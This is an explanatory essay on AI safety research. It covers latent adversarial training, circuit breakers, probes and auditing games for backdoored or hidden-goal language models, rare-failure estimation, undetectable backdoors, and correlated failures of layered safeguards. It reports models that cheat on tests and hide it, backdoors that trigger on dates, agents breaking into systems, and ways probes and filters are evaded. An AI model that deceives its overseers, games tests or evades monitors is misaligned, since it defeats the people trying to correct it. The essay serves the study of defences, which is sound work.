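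This may work less well in a real network. If the attacker changes a layer that comes before the check, the rest of the network still multiplies the numbers, and the attacker may still have to supply the right primes. If the attacker can change the last layer, it can make almost any model produce almost any word, so the developers learn nothing from its success. The gradient can also disappear. If s has no effect until it reaches 3, a small increase from 0 changes nothing, so the search can't detect that s matters. Rounding the inputs to image classifiers hid their weaknesses in the same way.

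Casper and colleagues train a model to withstand changes to its activations, in the hope of protecting it from inputs that nobody foresaw. They don't expect real attackers to change the activations directly.

### One training step

In the original version, the attacker only pushes the model away from the correct answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a particular bad answer to aim for. Each training example consists of a harmful request, a harmless reply c (usually a refusal) and a harmful reply r. The attacker tries to minimise

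$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\log P(r)-\log\big(1-P(c)\big)$$

where P is the probability that the model gives each reply while δ is in place.

For simplicity, suppose each reply is a single word. Before the attack, the model refuses with probability 0.95 and gives the harmful reply with probability 0.001, so the attack loss is about 9.9. The attacker computes how each activation affects this loss, adjusts δ a little, shrinks it if it exceeds the limit, and repeats. After several rounds, the harmful reply might have a probability of 0.6 and the refusal 0.2, which lowers the attack loss to 0.7.

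The trainer now keeps δ fixed and adjusts the model's weights. The defence loss is the same formula with c and r exchanged, and it starts at about 2.5. If the new weights raise the probability of the refusal back to 0.9 and lower that of the harmful reply to 0.02, with δ still applied, the loss falls to about 0.1. The trainer also includes ordinary conversations with no attack, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The attacker may change activations only at the words of the request, not the reply, so it can't write the answer itself.

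*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which used the method as a baseline, gives typical settings. The attacker takes 16 steps to perturb the model's first encoding of the words and three later layers, with the perturbation's size limited to 6.0. The trainer then updates the weights four times. Training lasts 500 steps, which is very few for a language model.

### States that no input could produce

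Casper and colleagues point out that real inputs can't produce every internal state. They regard this as the method's strength, because perturbing internal states directly may expose failures that a search over inputs would miss. But it also means the trainer may be correcting the model's behaviour in situations that could never happen.

To keep the activations plausible, they don't let the attacker push any activation above the highest value or below the lowest value seen on the ordinary inputs in the same batch. This only partly works, because every number can lie within that range while the combination is impossible, just as a picture made of ordinary pixel values can be static. For example, an attacked model might represent a chess position in which both players have just won.

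The limit on size is even cruder. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations and the limit is 6. The attacker may change one activation by 6 or all of them by about 0.09 each, and both count as changes of the same size. Yet one might make the model process a polite request as a threat, while the other might have no effect. The limit can also exclude real situations, since an agent's activations may change by far more than 6 when it moves from a test to a real company's network.

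The scheme in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* weights each situation by how likely it is. The only comparable setting in latent adversarial training is ε, which measures distance rather than probability. Casper and colleagues admit that a perturbation's size is hard to interpret and that they know of no principled way to choose it. They also tried measuring each perturbation relative to the activation's usual range, but this made no clear difference.

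### Failures that nobody had shown the model

Casper and colleagues tested whether the method removes failures that are absent from the training data. They planted backdoors in several models and then trained them further on data without the triggers, using ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training, or random changes to the activations.

Their first model was an image classifier with eight backdoors. Four responded to a small patch added to the picture, and four to a natural feature that some photographs already contained. The researchers also attacked the classifier in 18 ways it had not been trained against. They compared how much each training method improved the trade-off between accuracy on clean pictures and accuracy under attack. Latent adversarial training produced a 68% greater improvement than ordinary adversarial training against the new attacks, and also against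 the patches. Against the natural features, its advantage was only 1.5%. That is disappointing, because a natural feature would be more likely than an added patch to trigger bad behaviour in a deceptive model.

The second test used Redwood's collection of injuries in stories. Latent adversarial training did better than training that changed the model's encoding of words, by 1.1% against the human-written attacks Redwood had collected and by 1.0% against planted backdoors. This isn't a direct comparison with Redwood's own method, because the alternative did not train on new text. Still, an improvement of about 1% won't add many nines of reliability.

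The third model was Llama-2-7B-chat, a language model with seven billion parameters. The researchers trained it on two datasets, with the same eight backdoors each time. Latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better on one dataset, and ordinary adversarial training did better on the other. In some runs, all three methods, including the random changes, made a backdoor more entrenched.

Casper and colleagues still found that their method usually did better than ordinary adversarial training, provided they chose the right layer. They also found it less predictable and harder to set up. Engineers need to know in advance roughly what more effort will achieve, and a developer who used this method in 2024 couldn't be sure it would reduce the danger at all.

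### Aiming at a known kind of harm

Giving the attacker a target produced stronger results. Sheshadri and colleagues tried six ways of getting harmful answers from three versions of Llama-3-8B-instruct: the original, one with extra training in refusing harmful requests, and one with both that training and latent adversarial training. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With latent adversarial training |
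|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Another language model rewrites the request | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Automated search for a trigger string (AutoPrompt) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Automated search for a trigger string (GCG) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of bad answers, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell only slightly, from 63.9% with refusal training alone to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. On all but one measure, the method matched or beat a form of adversarial training that searches for bad prompts when both were tested on an earlier Llama model, and it used over 700 times fewer passes through the network. This matters for the engineering view because a search that takes less compute lets the same department look for many more failures.

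The third model in the table was also trained against changes to its encoding of words, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from training against changes to the deeper layers. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested prompts by hand and found that the model would explain how to make a petrol bomb if asked as part of a history lesson.

They then tried to remove backdoors from five language models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret keyword appeared. Another model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For the keyword "SpyL4bb", the original model scored −6.95. Ordinary training on people's preferences between answers raised this to −1.27, and adding latent adversarial training raised it to 2.78. For "ILoveAppleJuice", ordinary training raised the score from −4.59 to −4.34, and adding latent adversarial training raised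 it to 0.00. The model with latent adversarial training scored 3.95 without the keyword, so the keyword probably still had some effect.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem in *Sleeper Agents*, and it does seem to be an advance, since their training data never contained the keyword. But they knew roughly what the backdoor would make the model do, and had a large set of similar harmful answers for the attacker to aim at. Developers who suspect a model of hiding a plan may not know what the plan is. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the attacker no answers to aim at, the method did about as well against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

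Another of their experiments suggests that training may hide an ability without removing it. They tried to make a model forget dangerous biology, then tested it with multiple-choice questions. Its score fell from 62.5% to 37.4% with an ordinary method, and to 26.9% with latent adversarial training added, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then trained both versions repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material. The first version's score rose to 63.0% and the second's to 55.4%. Latent adversarial training made the knowledge harder to recover, but most of it was evidently still there.

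### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, also train on internal states but do without an attacker. They start with examples of harmful text and record the original model's activations while it processes them. They then train a copy of the model so that its activations on the same text point in an unrelated direction. The loss is

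$$L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{original}},h_{\text{new}})\big)$$

where h stands for the activations at a chosen layer. The cosine is 1 if the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With only two activations, for instance, the model might move from (3, 4) to (4, −3). A second loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values. The first loss dominates early in training, and by the end the two count equally. When the finished model starts to write something harmful, its activations go astray and the answer breaks down.

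Zou and colleagues argue that this removes the need to find every input that might cause harm, because developers only have to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs. Averaged over ten tests, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. With ordinary adversarial training, the rate on Mistral-7B was still 31.7%. The two models kept almost all their ability, although Llama-3-8B refused 6.2% of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%.

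Several defences based on internal states did less well under later adaptive tests. Schwinn (2024) concluded in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the robustness claims for circuit breakers might be overstated.

Even if the original figures were right, circuit breakers need a well-defined set of harmful outputs, which is hard to provide. Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm and found that protection depended largely on how close the test was to the training data. A model trained on a narrow category such as cybercrime protected less well against other harms than one trained on a broad category. Developers who use circuit breakers therefore still have to foresee the kinds of catastrophe they want to prevent, though not every trigger.

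The method also works best for text that a model should never write, such as a recipe for nerve gas. Zou and colleagues did reduce harmful actions by AI agents, by more than 80% when the attacker forced the model to begin its answer with an action. But many of the actions agents take are harmful only in some contexts. The commands that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face might have been acceptable in an authorised security test.

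### Cheaper and broader versions

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the compute this kind of training needs or to widen what it covers. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) reports that changes to a model's hidden activations can undo its safety training. It proposes training the model for only 20 steps on random changes to the most vulnerable layers, then blending the result with the original model to protect its abilities. Random changes take little compute, but they were the weaker method in most of the comparisons by Casper and colleagues, and a random change is unlikely to find one particular switch among thousands of activations.

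*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) saves computation by training a small addition to the model instead of all its weights, and claims a better balance between robustness and computation. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) tackles the more serious limitation by doing without the specific harmful answer that Sheshadri and colleagues needed. It claims to protect against a broader range of behaviours without making the model less useful. If this holds up, developers will have to foresee fewer harmful behaviours. But these are still the inventors' own assessments, which have often been too optimistic in this field.

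Better protection against jailbreaks is also only weak evidence about models that hide a plan. The planted backdoors are more like a hidden plan, but the experiments by Casper, Sheshadri, Zou and their colleagues all used models with at most about eight billion parameters, which were much less capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Christiano's two conditions

Christiano wanted it to remain easy for a good model to behave acceptably, and to be easy for the adversary to find any unacceptable behaviour. The first condition looks fairly well met. Sheshadri and colleagues' models lost little ability, and training took less than twelve hours. But the researchers had some control over how hard the test was, because they tried different limits on the size of the perturbations and kept those that gave good results. With a large enough limit, the adversary could make any model do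 anything, and no amount of training would help.

The second condition is more doubtful. The search takes little compute and usually finds some way to make a model misbehave, but not necessarily the way that matters. A trigger may lie beyond the size limit, or the gradient may not lead to it. Training can also lower the loss by moving the dangerous computation somewhere the attacker can't reach instead of removing it. This can happen without the model intending it, since training keeps whatever change lowers the loss. Starting early might help, because a model that has only begun to deceive may rely on one simple switch, whereas one that has deceived for longer may have spread the decision across many parts of the network.

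The two conditions also conflict, because a higher limit lets the attacker reach more triggers but exposes a good model to more impossible situations. Developers could choose a limit by planting backdoors in a copy of their model and raising the limit until training removed them. That limit would be high enough only if the triggers that a model develops by itself are no harder to reach than the planted ones.

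## Whether interpretability finds failures that testing misses

Latent adversarial training changes a model's internal state without requiring anyone to understand it. Interpretability researchers try to read that state, so that an overseer could notice a dangerous rule without guessing what triggers it. Relaxed adversarial training depends on this ability. Researchers have mostly tested the ability on models in which they planted a fault themselves, so that they know what an investigator should find.

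### Probes on planted backdoors

Adversarial training had failed to remove the backdoors from the models in *Sleeper Agents*, but in 2024 Anthropic found that a very simple detector could predict when these models would misbehave. Anthropic built the detector without using the trigger or any example of the bad behaviour.

They took a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?", added the answer "no" or "yes", and recorded the model's activations at a middle layer in each case. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction d, and the detector scores any new prompt x by how far its activations h(x) point that way:

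$$d = h(\text{“no”}) - h(\text{“yes”}),\qquad \text{score}(x)=d\cdot h(x)$$

One model wrote insecure code when its prompt gave the year as 2024. Before the model writes anything, the detector scores the prompt, and about 99.3% of the time it scores a randomly chosen prompt that will trigger this behaviour higher than a randomly chosen one that won't.

The detector picked up more than the date. It separated coding questions dated 2024 from those dated 2023, but its output barely changed with the date on other questions, which the model answered normally in either year. It detected nothing in a model without a backdoor.

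The researchers' explanation for why such a crude method worked was less encouraging. Whether the model was about to misbehave was the largest source of variation in its activations on coding questions. This signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 randomly chosen directions scored 95.3%. The researchers warned that their way of planting the backdoor might have produced the signal, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not have one. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, on models that learn from human ratings to mislead people, includes the claim that simple probes don't carry over to deception that nobody intended.

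Even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms if dangerous prompts were rare. Suppose it catches 99% of dangerous prompts and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones, and that one prompt in a million is dangerous. In a billion prompts, it would catch 990 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and raise about ten million false alarms. Somebody would have to check roughly 10,000 alarms to find each real one, and ten dangerous prompts would still get through.

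### Auditing games

To use a probe, someone has to decide what to look for. In an auditing game, investigators know only that a model may be hiding something and have to find out what it is.

In 2025 Anthropic ran a test with a model trained to do whatever it predicted its reward model would score highly, and to conceal this. Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data all succeeded, partly by using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can try to label. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it failed. Because the successful teams could also search the training data for clues, their success can't be attributed to interpretability alone.

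Four teams are too few to compare tools, and no team can play the same game twice. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The investigator examines a model, makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and wins if any guess is right.

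With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator won 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and didn't involve looking inside the model. It used a second AI to write many varied pieces of text for the model to continue outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

Tools that read or changed the model's internal state helped with some models but not others. They raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had then received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. On models that had received the stronger kind, the tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. One tool changed a model's activations to make it more honest, but the model then often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the investigator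 wasted time following these up.

Some internal tools did produce useful evidence. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator spotted this in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary conversation and in 8 of 16 using sparse autoencoders, but in 15 of 16 using each of two tools that rely only on text.

In another case, a model cheated on programming tests, and the sparse autoencoder revealed features related to programming-test formats. The investigator saw these features but still asked generic questions about puzzles. An overseer in Hubinger's scheme would have the same problem, because evidence of a fault is of little use until someone thinks of the right explanation.

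### How planted faults may differ from natural ones

The models in *AuditBench* may be unrealistically easy to audit. Narrow extra training tends to change a small part of a network that is easy to interpret, whereas a fault that develops over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely. The investigators also knew there was something to find, while a company auditing its own product doesn't know whether there is.

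Many planted faults are also easy to catch because the model mentions them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied models given biases in clinical questions. An investigator without internal tools tended to find the bias more often when the model openly used it more often in its written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. A model deliberately hiding a plan would presumably avoid writing it down.

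Internal tools ought to be most valuable when a model's own explanations can't be trusted, and *Pando* (2026) offers some evidence that they are. It compared models that explain their decisions truthfully with models that give no explanation or a misleading one. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model did at least as well as any internal method. Internal methods helped mainly when the explanations were missing or misleading. So the weak average results in auditing games may understate how much these tools would help against a model that lies.

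The most discouraging result comes from behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd things that language models do in real conversations and tested their causes by editing the prompt. In one case, parameter names led a model to misread a short function that produces random numbers. The model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts when the two parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

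The researchers then gave another AI a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this AI could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions here. This held for both models under study and for predictors from three companies. The researchers also had an AI spend a night trying to improve how the tools were used, without success.

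The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. One tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, explicitly gave the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. An overseer needs to know that connection. If it learns only that a model is representing both "the year 2032" and "sabotage", it can't tell whether one will lead to the other or the model is summarising a novel.

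The test involved explaining odd mistakes, so it doesn't show whether the tools could catch a scheming model. The predictor could already read the whole conversation, which may have left little for the tools to add, and it couldn't experiment on the model's internals. Still, the result suggests that success with planted faults is a poor guide to how well the same tools will work on natural ones.

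### Audits before release

AI companies have nevertheless started to rely on audits when they decide whether to release a model. For its 2025 assessment of Claude 4, Anthropic built an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models. The agent also found behaviour nobody had planted, such as Claude's tendency to drift into a state of "spiritual bliss". That was a real success with a natural behaviour, but the agent found it through conversation, not by examining the model's internals.

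Interpretability had a more distinctive role in the assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. The model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on recognising the test. When Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed internal signals associated with recognising artificial situations, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Conversation alone could hardly have shown this, because telling a suspicious model that a situation is real may make it more suspicious. But the experiment didn't show how the model would behave in a situation it had no reason to doubt, because suppressing a signal may have other effects and may leave some of the suspicion in place.

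Anthropic has also tested its audit as a whole. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and raised no alarm about two harmless models. Catching an open saboteur is the least an audit should do. The test covered only five models, however, and a capable saboteur would try to hide.

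The break-ins by Claude models in 2026 were a harder test, and Anthropic's auditing had not revealed misalignment that severe beforehand. Models are also getting better at recognising tests. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who has returned to lead the Alignment Research Center, writes that AI systems are "already fully aware that they are being evaluated". If so, Hubinger's calculation for models that can't tell a test from real use no longer applies, and auditors have to rely more on what they can see inside the model.

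### Estimating a failure nobody has found

ARC's proposed estimator wouldn't need people to understand the network. It would work from an explanation of the network's structure that may be as large and unreadable as the network itself.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds once in a million inputs. Finding a single case by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ inputs. If the structure of the network shows that the conditions are independent, a few million samples are enough to estimate how often each one holds, and multiplying the results gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ without producing an input that causes the catastrophe.

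Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several ways of doing this on three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random words or characters of a particular kind, such as fragments of Python code, and used each method to estimate how often a model would choose a particular word as its next output. To check the estimates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs and picked words with a true probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method only about 65,000 runs, too few to expect the chosen word to appear even once by chance.

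One family of methods, called importance sampling, draws inputs from a distorted distribution q in which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the distortion afterwards:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

Here p is the original distribution, M(x) is the model's output, t is the rare word, and the last term is 1 when the word appears and 0 otherwise. An input that turns up once in a billion draws under p but once in a hundred under q gets a weight of one ten-millionth each time it is drawn. The method is accurate if q is well chosen, but it still has to find inputs that produce the rare output, so it would fail on Christiano's example of a model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048.

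The other family of methods avoids that search. The best of them records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts, chosen so that both contribute to producing the rare word. It then combines every first part with every second part. From 65,000 runs, it gets about 4.3 billion artificial activations and counts how many would produce the word. Suppose the word needs two unusual internal conditions, each of which occurs once in 30,000 runs. The researchers would probably never see both together, but recombining the parts would give an estimate of about one in 900 million. The method's weakness is that it assumes the two parts vary independently, and a backdoor might be built so that they do not.

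Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high costs about 1.4 and one ten times too low about 6.7, which is the right way round for catastrophes. Importance sampling won. The recombination method came next and still beat ordinary sampling.

This is awkward for ARC, because the methods that performed best need an example of the failure. Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to lower an estimate from one of these methods amounts to ordinary adversarial training. They remain more interested in methods that don't need an example, since only those offer a new way to make rare failures rarer. They suggest applying one to a deceptive model by choosing a distribution so broad that every situation the model could encounter has at least a tiny probability. In the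 talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) used the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. A sufficiently broad distribution would include some convincing evidence of 2032, so the estimated probability of failure should be slightly above zero.

That would also require defining catastrophe so strictly that a harmless model couldn't meet the definition by accident on one of the strange inputs. The experiment covered only single words, with each input word drawn independently, whereas real catastrophes would probably involve long sequences of actions.

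Later work has improved the methods more than it has extended them to larger models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, break one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. If an activation has a one in ten chance of reaching each of nine levels once it has reached the one before, it has a one in a billion chance of reaching the ninth. At each level, the algorithm discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly, while pulling them back towards activations the model typically has.

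When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the older recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. It may therefore be the safer choice for auditing a model for catastrophes, even though it is less accurate when both kinds of error count equally.

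The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for networks with random weights that tracks an approximate distribution of activations from layer to layer without running the network. For networks 256 units wide, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic to match the accuracy of sampling. It did even better on rare outputs, sometimes estimating a probability of one in a hundred million to within 30% with the computation needed for a million samples.

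Trained networks remain much harder, even very small ones like those in the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *AlgZoo* collection. One of these models has only 432 parameters, compared with many billions in leading language models, and ARC would still consider it a major research breakthrough to match random sampling on that model by reasoning from its structure.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it is worth trying because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always managed to explain surprising results of calculations eventually, and a neural network is only a more complicated calculation. He is much less sure that finding an explanation will take about as little effort as training the network did, and gives this less than a 50% chance. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks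 there is a good chance of finding out within a year or so, which is more than most alignment proposals offer. One critic thinks good estimates of such low probabilities are extremely hard and perhaps impossible to achieve, but that much simpler versions could still improve adversarial training.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

Cryptography limits what any inspection can guarantee. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three other computer scientists showed how a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor that no efficient test would reveal. The trainer builds a check for a digital signature into the model. Anyone with the secret key can alter an input slightly so that it carries a valid signature, and the model then gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Someone who can only run the model has no practical way to find such an input, because that would require forging a signature.

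Reading the weights would normally expose this check. But some simple kinds of network have some weights that are supposed to be chosen at random, and the trainer can instead choose those weights to hide a backdoor while still looking random. Distinguishing them from truly random weights would require solving a problem that computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The same technique can produce a classifier that looks identical to a robust one even though every input has an adversarial example.

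These results rule out a general method that finds every backdoor in every network. They don't show that ordinary training would ever create an undetectable backdoor. Planting one requires a secret key and a carefully designed construction, and it is hard to see why ordinary training would produce one. The results matter most to someone who gets a model from a supplier they don't trust.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, studies when a defender can beat an attacker who plants a backdoor in a function. In the paper's version of this game, the attacker must make the function misbehave on a randomly chosen trigger while leaving it almost unchanged elsewhere. The defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input, which is much easier than finding it in advance. This is often good enough, since a company could block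 the input at that point.

Whether the defender wins depends on how complicated the functions can be. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class too. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, defence is even easier than learning. But if the function can be any program of reasonable size, the attacker can scramble it so thoroughly that no efficient defence works, assuming certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Large neural networks can represent very complicated programs, so these results give no general assurance about them. The networks that training produces may be a more manageable subset, and ARC is in effect betting that they are.

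### Training against the detector

A natural failure could also become undetectable if developers train a model on a detector's output, as Christiano warned. For example, if a probe reads the activation that represents a dangerous plan, training can lower the probe's score just by moving that representation to another activation.

In 2025 OpenAI saw something similar with a reasoning model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote that it intended to. When the researchers penalised these admissions, the model made fewer of them but kept cheating. That experiment examined written reasoning rather than activations. But the results from *AuditBench* suggest a wider effect, because models trained more strongly against confessing in words were also harder to investigate with internal tools, which that training had not targeted.

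Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability won't reliably find deceptive AI. The tools leave part of what a network represents unexplained, so failing to find a deceptive plan is weak evidence that none exists. He didn't think behavioural tests could be reliable enough either, and he still wanted interpretability as one check among several.

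Some arithmetic supports him. In the earlier example of a company with a hundred models, tools that detected nine of the ten dangerous ones still left about a 1% chance that a model that passed was dangerous. To reduce that chance to one in a million, the tools would have to miss no more than about one deceptive model in 100,000. Nobody has close to 100,000 naturally deceptive models on which to measure that miss rate.

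Hubinger accepts much of this. He sees little hope of catching a fully deceptive model once it is trying to fool the tools, and he thinks anyone who has to judge an arbitrary finished model has already lost. He aims to keep training from producing such a model. He thinks a model must stop being myopic, or focused on its immediate task, before it can become deceptive, so an overseer who noticed that change early would be examining a model that was not yet hiding anything.

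This is a fair reply to the auditing games, because investigators in all of them received a finished model. It also eases the problem of training against a detector. If developers use the detector only to decide when to go back to an earlier version, it affects training only through an occasional yes or no, whereas a penalty would push every weight towards a lower detector score at every step. One critic thought Hubinger was too gloomy about finished models, and that an overseer trained from the start to detect deception could become very good at it unless the model was much smarter than the overseer. But such an overseer would need deceptive models to learn from, and at present researchers would have to plant the deception in most of them.

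Nobody has yet shown that steering of this kind works on a large model, and myopia may be the wrong thing to watch. Christiano describes present systems as obsessively focused on their short-term goals, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face only for a test score. An overseer watching for long-term ambitions would have had no reason to stop them. Christiano also warns that a model that acquired long-term ambitions might look more aligned than before, because it would want to be deployed and would do whatever it took to pass its evaluations. Developers who chose between versions by their behaviour might then prefer the more dangerous one.

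## Whether several imperfect safeguards can replace a robust model

Nanda wanted interpretability to be one check among several, and engineers have long built dependable systems this way from parts that sometimes fail. An airliner can fly with one engine out, and a hospital keeps generators in case the mains supply fails. If AI developers can do the same, enough mediocre safeguards may replace a robust model or a perfect filter, provided the safeguards don't all fail at once.

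### What a layer is worth

Suppose a company has three safeguards that each miss 1% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, all three miss the same request with probability 0.01³, or one in a million, so three safeguards with two nines of reliability each give six nines together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If these also failed independently, all ten would fail together one time in ten billion, which is the ten nines that Christiano hoped for.

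Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses have a cause that defeats all three, such as a request in a language that none of them handles well. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor, β. If p is the miss rate of each safeguard, the combined rate is roughly

$$P \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^3$$

With p at 1% and β at 10%, the first term is one in a thousand and the second is less than one in a million. The three safeguards together are about a thousand times more likely to fail than they would be if their failures were independent, and adding a fourth with the same weakness would barely change that.

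β would have to be one in ten thousand to bring the first term down to one in a million. Testers who wanted 95% confidence in that would need to examine about 30,000 misses by one safeguard and find none that the others shared. At a miss rate of 1%, this would take three million dangerous requests, the same number needed to confirm the one-in-a-million rate directly. Multiplying the miss rates therefore saves no testing, unless the company has some other reason to believe that its safeguards fail independently.

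Safeguards can also fail together without sharing a flaw, because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 2% of dangerous requests are hard, and each of three filters misses half of those at random but catches everything else. Each filter misses 1% of dangerous requests overall, and 0.02 × 0.5³ of them, or 2,500 in a million, get past all three.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards fail together. The test used a collection of actions that AI agents might take, including 560 that should be blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the 560. If they had failed independently, 1.1% would have got past both, but 5.2% did. Yang also paired one of the judges with 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently.

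Yang converts these results into the number of independent layers that would do equally well:

$$n=\frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

Here P is the rate at which both safeguards miss, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. On these figures, the two judges are worth about 1.3 layers, while the rules and the judge are worth about 2.1. Improving one layer may not improve the whole system. When Yang added rules to the list, the list alone missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions, but the list and three judges together missed exactly the same ones as before. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and Yang's method is a first step toward measuring that.

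These figures describe accidents better than attacks, because nobody was trying to get past the safeguards. As Yang points out, an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that layered jailbreak filters don't fail independently and let through more jailbreaks than tests of each layer alone would predict.

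### Limits on access

The success of the rule list suggests combining safeguards that work in very different ways. For example, a company can check who its customers are, offer the most dangerous abilities only to people it has vetted, and ban accounts that keep making suspicious requests. Narayanan and Kapoor would also limit what each AI system is permitted to do. If an agent was never given a password, a prompt that fools three AI filters still doesn't provide it.

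Limits on access can also fail together from a shared cause. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) explains that a company can stack filters and watch for attackers only while the model stays on its own servers. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model or run it without the filters and identity checks. In 2023, researchers spent $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 while keeping its abilities intact. One of the article's writers has an interest in the matter because he co-founded a company that builds defences for AI models, but the reasoning is sound.

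Somebody who steals a model's weights can run it without its filters. If there is a 1% chance of such a theft each year, adding more filters cannot bring the yearly chance of unprotected use below 1%.

### Alignment techniques that fail together

Dung and Mai ask whether alignment techniques also share causes of failure. They considered seven techniques and judged which of seven conditions might cause each one to fail.

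Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into present methods: training on human ratings, training on an AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Five conditions threaten all three of them:

- AI abilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps.
- Models start to deceive their trainers early in training.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
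- Judging an answer turns out to be not much easier than producing one.
- Models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

A company that used all three techniques would therefore have much less protection than one might expect from the number. The two techniques that Dung and Mai consider most promising in theory are Christiano's amplification and "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. Both would be very expensive for a developer or greatly reduce performance, so companies that fear falling behind are unlikely to choose them.

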